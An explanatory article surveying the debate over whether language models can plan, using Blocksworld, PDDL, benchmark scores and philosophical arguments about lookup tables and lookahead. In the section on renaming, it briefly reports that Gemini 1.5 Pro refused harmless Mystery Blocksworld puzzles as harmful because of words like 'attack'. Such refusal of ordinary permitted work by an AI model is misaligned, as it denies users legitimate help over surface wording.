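# Whether Language Models Can Plan

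## Planning problems, language models and the question in dispute

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that turns a given situation into a desired one. Its programs date back to the early 1970s, and its standard problems range from puzzles to elevator control and manufacturing. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were developed outside this field. Their basic training is to continue text, using enormous collections of human writing as examples. They will still write a plan when asked, whether for a wedding or for rearranging a pile of blocks. Since 2022, researchers have disputed whether the models work out such plans or only reproduce and adapt similar plans from their training data.

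### Planning tasks and valid plans

A planning task consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is a list of the facts that hold at some moment, for instance that block B is on the table. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold for the action to be possible, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if every action's preconditions hold when the action occurs and the goal holds after the last one.

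In symbols, Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning*, define a task by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that takes a state and an action and gives the next state, an initial state s₀ and a set of goal states G. A solution is a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ such that sᵢ₊₁ = T(sᵢ, aᵢ) at every step and the final state sₙ belongs to G. For the simplest kind of task, which researchers call classical, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, spell out what T does. An action a has a set of preconditions, a set add(a) of facts it makes true and a set del(a) of facts it makes false. If all its preconditions are in the current state s, then

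T(s, a) = (s ∖ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

In words: strike out the deleted facts, then write in the added ones. If a precondition is missing, the action is unavailable in s.

Planning problems are usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998, mainly to make an international planning competition possible. A PDDL description consists of a domain file, which gives the kinds of facts and the actions, and a task file, which gives the particular objects, the initial state and the goal.

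The best-known test domain is Blocksworld, in which a single hand rearranges stacks of blocks on a table, one block at a time. A block is "clear" when nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it. There are four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X clear, X on table, hand empty | holding X | X clear, X on table, hand empty |
| Put down X | holding X | X clear, X on table, hand empty | holding X |
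| Stack X on Y | holding X, Y clear | X on Y, X clear, hand empty | holding X, Y clear |
| Unstack X from Y | X on Y, X clear, hand empty | holding X, Y clear | X on Y, X clear, hand empty |

### An example with three blocks

Suppose that C sits on A, that A and B are on the table, and that the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The PDDL task file is short:

```
(define (problem three-blocks)
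  (:domain blocksworld)
  (:objects a b c)
  (:init (on c a) (ontable a) (ontable b)
         (clear b) (clear c) (handempty))
  (:goal (and (on a b) (on b c))))
```

The goal has two parts, and the obvious approach is to achieve one and then the other. It goes wrong in either order.

If putting A on B comes first, the hand has to move C from A to the table before it can stack A on B. B then has to go onto C, but the hand can only lift a clear block, and B is underneath A. The hand must take A off again, which undoes the part of the goal already achieved.

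Starting with B on C looks even easier, since both blocks are clear and two actions suffice, but it leaves A at the bottom of a tower, under C and B. Freeing A then requires lifting B off C, which again undoes the finished part.

Gerald Sussman, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described this difficulty in the early 1970s, and it became known as the Sussman anomaly. Many planning programs of that time had trouble with it because they handled subgoals one after another. A planner can solve the problem by interleaving the two subgoals. It clears A, the first step towards putting A on B, then puts B on C before putting A on B. The resulting plan can be checked state by state in the following table.

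| Step | Action | Preconditions, all true | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | | C on A; A and B on table; B and C clear; hand empty |
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C on A, C clear, hand empty | Holding C; A and B on table and clear |
| 2 | Put down C | holding C | A, B and C on table and clear; hand empty |
| 3 | Pick up B | B clear, B on table, hand empty | Holding B; A and C on table and clear |
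| 4 | Stack B on C | holding B, C clear | B on C; A and C on table; A and B clear; hand empty |
| 5 | Pick up A | A clear, A on table, hand empty | Holding A; B on C; C on table; B clear |
| 6 | Stack A on B | holding A, B clear | A on B; B on C; C on table; A clear; hand empty |

The plan is valid because every action was available when its turn came and the last state contains both "A on B" and "B on C". It is also as short as possible, since all three blocks have to move at least once (A and B must leave the table, and C is in the way) and each move takes two actions, one to grasp and one to release. A planner that reached either dead end above could still back out and finish with a valid plan of ten actions instead of six. Researchers call the search for any valid plan satisficing planning, and the search for a shortest or lowest-cost one optimal planning.

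### Classical planners

Finding the six steps is harder than checking them. A classical planner is a search program that accepts any task written in PDDL and looks for a valid plan. The simplest kind starts at the initial state and tries every available action, which in the example means unstacking C and picking up B. It then tries every action available in each resulting state, and continues this way until it reaches a goal state. This is easy with three blocks, which can stand in only 13 arrangements, but ten blocks can stand in nearly 59 million. Practical planners therefore use heuristics, which are quick estimates of how far a state is from the goal, to decide which states to explore first.

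Two properties make such programs attractive. A planner is sound if it returns only valid plans, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) point out in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that a language model guarantees neither. A verifier, a program that automates the check done by hand in the table above, can make up for the lack of soundness by filtering out invalid plans. Much of the research uses VAL, the standard verifier for PDDL. Completeness is harder to recover, because a verifier cannot supply a plan that the model never proposed.

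Classical planning gets these properties by assuming that the planner knows the whole state, that each action has exactly one outcome and that nothing else changes the state. Someone also has to write the PDDL, and a small mistake in it can ruin every later step. Cao, Men and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Planning*, give this as one reason for interest in language models, which accept a problem in ordinary words.

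### How a language model produces a plan

A language model of the usual, autoregressive kind produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model is a neural network that takes in the text so far and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A surrounding program picks one according to those probabilities, attaches it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the result. The probability of a whole text is thus a product of many small predictions:

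p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The numbers come from pre-training, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, often billions of them, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text.

Given the Blocksworld rules and the three-block task, a model might write "unstack", then "C", then "from", then "A". Cao and colleagues describe the ideal case as choosing the action sequence with the highest predicted probability given the initial state. In a variant they call closed-loop planning, the model picks one action at a time and sees the new state before picking the next. Both versions maximise a probability, with no separate term for whether an action's preconditions hold. If the output follows the rules, it does so because training has made legal continuations likely. If the model opens with "pick up A", which is illegal while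 C sits on top of A, all its later tokens will depend on text that contains an illegal step.

A model can recover from a mistake if it has space to write something other than the answer. Intermediate tokens are the text that a model writes before its final answer, which may include a restatement of the rules, the state after each action, or a false start and a correction. They also give the model more computation, since the network does a roughly fixed amount of work per token. They are commonly called a "chain of thought" or "reasoning trace". In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) object to "reasoning trace", and even more to "thinking", because, they argue, such words imply steps like those a person would take. They accept that the tokens improve results. They use "intermediate tokens" only for the raw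 text, not for the cleaned-up summary that some companies show users instead.

### Reasoning models

Older models would write intermediate tokens if a user asked them to work step by step. Reasoning models have had extra training to do this at length, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and makes them more probable. The first was OpenAI's o1, released in 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how a Chinese company trained a model of this type with a method that is surprisingly simple at its core.

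DeepSeek started from a pre-trained model and gave it problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic. A fixed template told the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. For each problem the model produced 16 attempts. A simple program scored them, with one reward for a correct final answer and another for keeping to the format. The training algorithm then compared each attempt with the rest of its group, using the formula

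advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each of those gets an accuracy reward of 1 and the other 12 get 0. Counting only this reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. If all 16 fail, their rewards are identical and the algorithm has no difference to learn from.

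This scheme does not score the content of the intermediate tokens, so an attempt with muddled reasoning and a correct answer earns the same accuracy reward as a clear one. Even so, the intermediate text grew steadily longer during training, with more checking and exploration of alternatives, and the score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the version it released as R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance.

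Planning suits this kind of training, as arithmetic does, because a program can check the answers. Kambhampati and colleagues describe the process as compiling the verifier's signal into the model's parameters. This complicates the argument about whether models plan "by themselves", because an external checker helped train them.

### The parties to the dispute

A correct answer to the three-block problem would be weak evidence that a language model can plan, because the example has been in textbooks for decades and its solution may have appeared many times in the model's training data. Everyone in the debate accepts a verifier's result on whether a plan is valid. They disagree about how the model produces the plan and how far its success will carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

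The sceptical side is centred on a group at Arizona State University around Subbarao Kambhampati and Karthik Valmeekam. Early in the dispute, the group released *PlanBench* (2022), a set of test problems that includes Blocksworld. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that autoregressive models cannot plan or check plans on their own, and that what looks like planning is probably "approximate retrieval", the rebuilding of likely plans from patterns in the training data. It recommends using the models to propose candidate plans, which sound outside verifiers then test. A survey by Aghzal and colleagues also favours combining language models with traditional planners over using the models alone.

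Among the optimists, Corrêa and colleagues argue that the newest models can solve hard PDDL tasks unaided, and they suggest that training for reasoning is the likely cause. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, base their case on model size. They study latent planning, in which the network represents a later word before writing it, and that representation shapes the words leading up to it. The two claims are compatible, but the first concerns finished plans of many steps, while the second concerns what happens inside a network as it writes a sentence.

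Given that difference, a third group says the answer depends on what "planning" means. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, argue that even on PDDL tasks the word covers two separate abilities. The first is working out whether an action is available now and what it would change. The second is working out which states are reachable and which facts must become true at some point on any route to the goal. In the three-block example, seeing that the hand can pick up B immediately uses the first ability, while seeing that A must be clear at some point uses the second.

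## What a system must do to count as planning

A valid plan is not enough to settle whether the system behind it was planning. Researchers have relied on at least four requirements:

- Generality: the system produces valid plans for a wide class of tasks that it has not met before.
- Lookahead: it finds those plans by predicting the consequences of actions and comparing the alternatives.
- Guarantees: it is sound and complete, and it recognises tasks that have no solution.
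- Latent planning: while producing an early step it already represents a later one, and that representation helps to determine the early step.

Three imagined systems, each given the three-block task, help to keep these apart.

The lookup table has a row for every possible state, and each row gives the next action. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, and there are 9 more states in which the hand is holding a block, so the table needs 22 rows for this goal. The trained policy is a neural network trained on many solved tasks. It takes in the current state and the goal, scores every action in one pass and outputs the best-scoring one, without working out where any of them leads. The search program tries out actions on an internal copy of the state until it finds a sequence that reaches the goal. Suppose all three output the same six steps, starting with removing C from A.

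### Planning knowledge and its assembly

In their 2024 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues divide solving a planning task into two parts and count only the second as planning. The first is having planning knowledge, which includes the actions with their preconditions and effects, standard recipes for common jobs, and plans that worked before. The second is assembling this knowledge into an executable plan that accounts for how subgoals and resources interfere with one another.

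Their example is a wedding plan. A language model can easily list a venue, invitations, a caterer and a photographer in a sensible order, and a reader who doesn't intend to carry out the list may take it for a complete plan. The interactions between the items appear when someone tries to use it. The invitations need a date, the date depends on when the venue and the caterer are both free, and the deposit for the venue may leave too little money for the food. A list can include all the right items and still fail on any of these points. In the three-block task, planning knowledge includes knowing that a block must be clear before it can move, while assembly includes seeing that finishing "A on B" first is a mistake because it buries B.

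The distinction gives sceptics a reason to discount some reported successes. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that several papers claiming planning ability used tasks with a single subgoal, used worlds where a wrong step did no lasting harm, or relied on a person to resolve the conflicts through repeated prompting. When they relaxed their own test domains so that actions no longer interfered with one another, language models guessed executable plans more often. They also warn against confusing acting with planning. A model that can call outside software can start an action, but this does not ensure that a series of actions will reach the goal.

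The distinction between assembling a plan and recalling one is harder to apply when a model has already met a very similar task. The model can then reuse the old plan without assembling a new one, and the output alone does not show that it did so.

### Generality and the lookup table

Generality is close to what most users want from a planner, and Corrêa and colleagues rely on it when they argue from the hard PDDL tasks that recent models have solved. But it requires the tasks to be unseen, which is hard to establish for a model trained on much of the web. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) compares the difficulty to the interview question of why manhole covers are round. The first candidates had to work out an answer, but a good answer today mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions. Kambhampati accepts that it is hard to tell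 memory from problem-solving in people too. For planning tasks, he proposes renaming the actions and objects, which makes remembered text less useful without changing the underlying problem.

One philosophical argument implies that even perfect performance would not be enough. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to anything an interrogator types. Block imagines programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour, an enormous but finite number. Each time the interrogator types a line, a simple machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line. The machine can keep up its side of any conversation, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark beforehand.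 He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. The 22-row table is a tiny version of this machine, since whoever filled in the rows did the planning.

One objection is that such machines could not exist. Block cites a rough estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's conversation, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a definition fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. That reply is fair when the question is about a definition, but researchers studying language models want to explain real systems, so the size of the table matters to them. A table for ten blocks would need about 105 million rows for a single goal, and about six quadrillion if any arrangement could be the goal.

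Planning researchers had a similar argument in 1989, over programs that look up their response to each situation in a stored table. Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, calculated that with n independent yes-or-no sensors, the table generally needs on the order of 2ⁿ components. To stack nine blocks to spell "fruitcake", for example, it must cover more than 9!, or 362,880, situations. He concluded that an agent has to think before it acts. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, answered that storing responses saves time but uses more space, an ordinary trade-off in computing. Another reply in the same issue, *Penguins Can Make Cake*, described Blockhead, a program of a type Ginsberg had criticised, which solved the fruitcake problem efficiently.

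A small program can produce valid plans without looking ahead. One rule for Blocksworld is to put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up. This rule gives a valid plan for any number of blocks, and on the three-block task it gives the same six steps as a search. A lookup table would be too large to explain a language model's success on large new tasks, but a compact rule suited to the domain could still explain it. Asking for a shortest plan is a better test, because the rule wastes moves whenever part of a goal tower is already standing.

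Drew McDermott, one of the developers of PDDL, challenged Block's conclusion more directly. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), he starts with a program that accurately models a person's mind and rewrites it in mechanical steps that leave its behaviour unchanged. One step replaces a loop with written-out copies of its contents, and another creates a separate branch for every possible input. For a conversation of fixed length, the result is equivalent to Block's table. McDermott finds no step at which the program would plausibly stop being intelligent.

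We can turn the search program into a table in the same way, by running it from each of the 22 states and saving its first action. Whether the resulting table plans or only stores the results of planning depends partly on how we define planning. But the two differ in practice, because the search program can handle a fourth block and the table has no row for it. Fine-tuning, or training a finished language model further on chosen examples, raises the same issue when the examples are solved planning tasks. Kambhampati sides with Block and thinks such training turns planning into retrieval from memory, even if the model's guesses improve.

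### Lookahead and the difference between plans and habits

Cognitive scientists often define planning partly by the process involved. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) defines it as mentally simulating the future consequences of possible actions and choosing the course with the highest expected value. By this standard the lookup table does not plan, however good its answers. Kambhampati sets a similar standard by distinguishing principled reasoning from finding patterns that happen to give the right answer.

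Researchers usually define planning precisely using reinforcement learning's distinction between model-based and model-free control. A model-based controller has a model, either given or learned, of which states its actions lead to. It works through a tree of possible futures and chooses the branch with the highest total reward. A model-free controller stores a value for each action, based on past outcomes, and favours actions with high values. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* likens this store to a look-up table, which takes little computation to use but is slow to adapt. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, connect the two kinds of control with goal-directed action and habit in animals and people.

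Experimenters can tell goal-directed action from habit by changing what the action is worth. They train a rat to press a lever for food, make that food unpalatable, and then let the rat press again while no food arrives. A rat that presses because it expects the food immediately presses less, while a rat acting from habit keeps pressing, because the value it has stored for pressing dates from when the food was good and only new experience can change it. In a related test, experimenters make the food equally available without pressing, and goal-directed animals again press less. Long training can turn goal-directed behaviour into habit in both rats and people.

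A planning task allows the same kind of test. Suppose the table in the three-block task now has room for only two stacks. The old second step, putting C down, is now illegal because A and B already take up the space. The search program will avoid that step if it is given the new rule, but the lookup table will still output it.

The test is harder to interpret for language models because the rules are part of their input. A network trained on enough variations might connect a changed rule with a changed action without simulating anything. Kuperwajs and colleagues report a similar problem in research on people, where sophisticated model-free learning can look model-based, and model-based planning from wrong assumptions can look model-free. They call planning inherently unobservable, and researchers mostly infer it by fitting computational models to people's choices.

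Ginsberg suggested another sign of thinking, that extra effort improves the result. More time can help a search program with a hard task, but it doesn't improve a lookup table's answers. Kambhampati and colleagues noted that a language model spends constant time on each token, and took this as proof that the model could not be reasoning in a principled way on its own. Intermediate tokens weaken that argument because they add computation.

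The requirement becomes unfair if it allows only one procedure. A program can search backwards from the goal as well as forwards, and people take many shortcuts. Block imagines Martians who behave as we do but process information differently, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He rules out only certain processes, such as reading out stored replies.

### Guarantees

Guarantees matter most to people who will rely on a plan without checking it themselves. Kambhampati and colleagues want an outside verifier so that plans can come with such guarantees.

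*Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, 2000) gives exact definitions of soundness and completeness for systems that choose one action at a time. Such a system is sound if every action it outputs is possible in the current state and it reports success exactly when the goal holds. It is complete if, whenever a solution exists, following its actions reaches the goal in a finite number of steps. For unsolvable tasks, the paper separately defines a weaker property, reporting failure eventually, and a stronger one, reporting it before taking any action. The three-block task with room for two stacks is unsolvable because the blocks can reach only four arrangements, and the goal is not one of them. The right response is to report failure without moving any blocks.

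A planner that replans after each step can fail to reach its goal even if every plan it makes is valid. One example from Jonsson and colleagues amounts to two switches, with the goal of turning on the left one. A planner might propose flipping the right switch and then turning on the left, which is valid but longer than necessary. If it replans after each step, it may propose flipping the right switch first every time and never turn on the left.

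They also prove that a fast and compact system of this kind cannot be complete for planning tasks in general. Fast means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the task's size, and compact means the same for its memory. The proof assumes, as most complexity theorists do, that the "polynomial hierarchy", a series of increasingly hard classes of problems, does not collapse to one of its lower levels.

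The argument turns logic puzzles into planning tasks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses with three terms each, and the question is whether some choice of true and false for its n variables satisfies them all. In the planning version, the actions set variables and tick off satisfied clauses, and the goal is to have every possible clause ticked. All puzzles with n variables share the same actions and goal and differ only in the initial state, where clauses not in the puzzle are already ticked. A solution takes at most 8n³ + 2n steps. A fast, compact and complete system could therefore settle any such puzzle by running for that long, and the hierarchy would then collapse by a known theorem.

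An enormous lookup table can solve every problem quickly, and a compact search program can solve every problem if it is allowed to be slow. A trained policy that is both fast and small has to fail on some problems, at least in the general case.

Requiring guarantees is too strict a test of whether something plans. People offer none, yet we still accept that they can plan. Classical planners' guarantees hold only in theory, since completeness assumes unlimited time and memory, and every real run has limits. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) shows that completeness can matter little under such limits. Language models wrote both simple policies, which were sound but incomplete, and heuristics for a complete search. The search alone solved 397 tasks, while a combination that used either the policy or the search, depending on which did better in validation, solved 630.

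Completeness on its own can also be worthless as evidence of planning. A program could generate random action sequences and pass them to a verifier. It would never return an invalid plan and, given unlimited time, would almost surely find a valid one if one exists, but it would be odd to say that it plans.

### Latent planning

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) defines latent planning by two conditions. Suppose the first line of a couplet ends in "grab it" and a model ends the second with "rabbit". First, some internal feature, a pattern of activity linked to a concept, must already favour "rabbit" before the model writes it. Second, suppressing the feature at that early point must change the next word and at least one of the words in between, and must make "rabbit" disappear. If suppression has an effect only immediately before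 the rhyme, the paper calls the process improvisation.

This definition has the advantage of requiring a causal experiment, and researchers have applied it and related tests to several models. But it covers only part of what other researchers mean by planning, since a model could satisfy both conditions for one later word and still produce an invalid plan. Nainani and colleagues also decline to classify cases where the later word already appears in the prompt, because the network may just be attending to it there. A Blocksworld prompt names all the blocks and actions, so researchers would need to adapt the method for such tasks.

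### Where the requirements disagree

The three imagined systems produced the same six steps, but they do not meet the same requirements:

| Requirement | Lookup table | Trained policy | Search program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Only for states with a row | As far as its training carries over | Any PDDL task, if time allows |
| Lookahead | No | No | Yes |
| Guarantees | Yes, if every row is right | No | Yes, with unlimited time and memory |
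| Latent planning | No | Possibly, depending on its internal workings | Yes, during the search |

The lookup table has the guarantees that language models lack, but it is the standard example of something that does not plan. Without looking ahead, the trained policy could solve more new tasks than a search program with a tight time limit. The search program's last entry also needs a qualification, because the steps near the goal determine which first step the program keeps only during the search. Once the list is finished, later steps no longer affect earlier ones.

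Which requirement matters depends on why someone is asking. A person scheduling deliveries needs valid plans for those deliveries and has little reason to care how the model found them. Whether a model looks ahead is more useful for predicting where it will fail, since a system that works out consequences should cope better with unfamiliar rules.

### What would count as evidence

| Requirement | Evidence for a language model | Evidence against |
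|---|---|---|
| Generality | Valid plans for newly generated tasks with interacting subgoals, including larger tasks than those in training and tasks with unfamiliar names | Success only on well-known domains, or only where subgoals do not interact |
| Lookahead | An immediate and correct change of plan after a change of rule or goal; better results with more computation; internal predictions of later states that affect the choice of action | Old plans that persist under new rules; no gain from extra computation; no sign of predicted states, or none that affects the choice |
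| Guarantees | A proof that covers the whole system | One invalid plan that the system presents as valid, or one solvable task that it can never solve |
| Latent planning | Earlier steps that change when researchers suppress the representation of a later one | Suppression that affects only the later step itself |

One invalid plan is enough to show that a planner is unsound, but a thousand valid plans do not prove that it is sound. Language models working alone are already known to be unsound, so it is more useful to measure how often they fail, including how often they offer a plan for a task that has no valid one.

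Systems can meet the other requirements to different degrees, and should be compared on them under similar conditions. If a classical planner gets half an hour for a task but a language model must answer without any intermediate tokens, the model's answer reveals little about what it could do with similar resources. Unfamiliar names do not affect a classical planner, but they may slow a person down, so a drop in a model's score when the names are unfamiliar is not enough to show that it was retrieving plans. The drop is stronger evidence of retrieval if the model had room to work through the task and still failed.

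## Tests of ordinary language models and the retrieval argument

From 2022 to 2024, sceptics based much of their case on a simple experiment. They took a planning task that a language model could solve, changed the names in it, and checked whether the model could still solve it. They tested ordinary language models, which lacked a reasoning model's extra training. Those models and their scores are now out of date, but researchers still use the tests and still argue about what they prove.

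### The retrieval argument

The argument that Kambhampati and colleagues make has four steps:

1. Language models learn to continue text, so they answer planning questions by completing familiar patterns.
2. Changing the names in a task makes no difference to a planner.
3. Language models that solve ordinary planning tasks fail almost completely when the names change.
4. Their successes on the ordinary tasks therefore come from approximate retrieval.

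Kambhampati begins by describing language models as very large n-gram models, which predict each token from a fixed number of earlier ones. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, used about 3,000. Such a model rebuilds a likely plan token by token, rather than looking up a stored one as a database would. He calls this retrieval approximate because the model may mix parts of several plans. The mixing explains both how a model can write something new and why it makes things up. Kambhampati sees nothing in this process that resembles a search.

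The second step is true of classical planners. They treat names as arbitrary labels, so they explore the same states whether an action is called "unstack" or "feast". Valmeekam and colleagues note that Drew McDermott relied on this in 1998, when he put disguised domains into the international planning competition to check that the programs were independent of any particular domain.

The third step is an experimental result. The fourth is an inference to the best explanation. If a model retrieves plans, it should fail on text unlike anything in its training data, whereas a planner should perform as well as it does on familiar text.

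### Scores from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1

Kambhampati's group started testing GPT-3 in the summer of 2022, when most claims about planning were based on anecdotes. In an early version of their study, Valmeekam and colleagues reported that about 3% of the plans from GPT-3 and similar models were valid.

The group then tested GPT-4, the best model of 2023. Each prompt explained the rules in English, and some prompts added a solved example. A program translated the answer into PDDL and VAL checked it. The Blocksworld set had 600 tasks with three to five blocks. In Logistics, a second domain, trucks carry packages within cities and aircraft carry them between cities. There were also two disguised versions of Blocksworld, both known as Mystery Blocksworld, one with misleading words and the other with random strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 averaged about 12% valid plans across the domains, but the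 average hides large differences:

| Domain | No example | One example | One example with every state written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (600 tasks) | 210 | 206 | 214 |
| Logistics (200 tasks) | 15 | 28 | – |
| Mystery, misleading words (600 tasks) | 1 | 26 | 54 |
| Mystery, random strings (600 tasks) | 0 | 12 | – |

*PlanBench*, the group's set of about 26,250 prompts, also tests skills related to planning. GPT-4 correctly predicted the state that follows a series of actions only 32% of the time. This is some evidence against the view that it found its plans by simulating their consequences, although an answer counted as correct only if the whole state was right.

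Another *PlanBench* test is harder to explain by retrieval alone. The prompt gives a task and a valid plan for it, then repeats the task with the parts of the goal in a different order, so the model only has to copy the plan. GPT-4 and the much weaker InstructGPT-3 both got about 77% right, but on new tasks GPT-4 scored 34% and InstructGPT-3 scored 7%. GPT-4's advantage on new tasks therefore did not come from being better at copying a plan from the prompt. Sceptics can reply that GPT-4 had more training text to retrieve from.

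By 2024 scores on ordinary Blocksworld had risen a good deal. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, compared ten ordinary models on the same 600 tasks. These are results for six of them, using whichever prompt worked better, with or without an example:

| Model | Blocksworld, valid plans | Mystery Blocksworld, valid plans |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 21 |
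| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 346 | 19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 241 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 210 | 26 |

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did best on ordinary Blocksworld, with 62.6%. No model reached 5% on the Mystery version with these prompts, and the only score above 5% was GPT-4's 9% with the longer prompt. Several newer models did far better than GPT-4 on the ordinary tasks but no better on the disguised ones, as we would expect if the retrieval argument is right.

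### The three-block plan in disguise

The misleading version of Mystery Blocksworld replaces the four actions and the facts about blocks as follows:

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| Pick up, put down | Attack, succumb |
| Stack, unstack | Overcome, feast |
| X is clear | Province X |
| X is on the table | Planet X |
| The hand is empty | Harmony |
| Holding X | Pain X |
| X is on Y | X craves Y |

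The three-block task from the first section now starts with these facts: C craves A, planet A, planet B, province B, province C and harmony. The goal is that A craves B and B craves C. The plan has the same six steps as before:

| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A |
| 2 | Put down C | Succumb C |
| 3 | Pick up B | Attack B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Overcome B from C |
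| 5 | Pick up A | Attack A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Overcome A from B |

The prompt still contains everything needed to find this plan. Under one rule, for example, attacking an object requires "province" and "planet" for that object, and "harmony". "Attack A" is illegal at the start because "province A" is not among the facts. Anyone who pictures the blocks in the ordinary version can see that C is in the way, but finding this out in the Mystery version requires comparing the rule with the list of facts.

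Valmeekam and colleagues print GPT-4's answers to one task in both vocabularies. In the task, a yellow block sits on an orange one, a red block sits on a blue one, and the orange block must end up on the red one. Given the task in ordinary words, GPT-4 put the yellow and red blocks on the table and then stacked orange on red. That plan is valid, though moving the red block added two unnecessary steps.

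In the Mystery version, the yellow block becomes object D. GPT-4 began by attacking D, which is equivalent to picking the block up from the table, even though it was not on the table. It made this error even when the prompt required it to write out each state. It correctly listed the starting facts, which did not include "planet D" (meaning D is on the table), but then listed "planet D" among the preconditions that the state satisfied.

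### What failure under renaming shows

In that example GPT-4 went wrong before it needed to look ahead. It failed to check whether an action was available, which is the first of the two abilities that Huang and colleagues distinguish. A Mystery task requires a model to apply rules stated in unfamiliar words, keep track of the state and look ahead. A failure at any of these produces an invalid plan, so the score alone does not show where the model failed.

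The second step of the argument is also open to question. It holds for programs that ignore what names mean, but a planner could use those meanings to decide what to try. A reader who sees "block" and "table" knows that towers are built from the bottom up and that an object cannot be in two places at once. Renaming removes this help for people too. The human volunteers in the study by Valmeekam and colleagues worked only on ordinary Blocksworld, so their results do not show how much people depend on meaningful names.

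Misleading words may also hurt performance by suggesting something false. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery prompts because, according to its output, doing so would be harmful. Presumably words such as "attack" and "pain" caused the refusal, not any difficulty with planning. The random strings avoid this problem, and GPT-4 did no better with them, so misleading associations cannot be the whole explanation. But short invented words would have been a fairer test, because a model has to read and copy a string like "xptxjrdkbi3pqsqr" as a series of fragments.

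The experiments refute the strong claim that these models could plan in any domain when given its rules, but they do not show how the models solved the ordinary tasks. Someone who can do long division might fail if every digit were replaced by an unfamiliar symbol, but that failure would not show that the person had memorised the answers to earlier divisions.

Sceptics have other evidence that does not depend on new names. GPT-4 failed about two-thirds of the ordinary tasks, none of which had more than five blocks. Its score without an example fell from 35% to 18% when the same tasks, with their usual names, were written in PDDL instead of English. Even under the group's relaxed rules, where every action was always possible and no action made a fact false, about 39% of its plans failed to reach the goal. A system that reliably worked out the consequences of its actions would do better. *Chasing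 Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), which used the same disguise, reports a more direct sign of retrieval, that the model tended to ignore the new vocabulary and answer with the original Blocksworld actions.

The idea of approximate retrieval also has a weakness, because it can explain almost any result. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 solved Blocksworld tasks, and it then solved 122 of the 600 test tasks. They concluded that fine-tuning had a limited effect, but the same model had solved only 6 when given one example in the prompt. Kambhampati would count even a larger gain as better retrieval. If success on new tasks can always be attributed to retrieval, the claim needs a test it could fail. Renaming provides one, and reasoning models soon did much better on it.

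### Asking a model to check its own plan

Some researchers hoped that a model could correct bad first answers by criticising and revising them, because many computational problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. The sceptics replied that this difference is irrelevant to a system that retrieves its answers, because it would retrieve its criticisms too.

*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested this with graph colouring. The task is to colour the points of a network with a limited number of colours so that no two linked points match. It is not a planning task, but an answer is easy to check by comparing the colours at the two ends of each link. GPT-4 coloured 16 of 100 small networks correctly at the first attempt. When it could criticise and revise its answer up to 15 times, it ended with only one correct.

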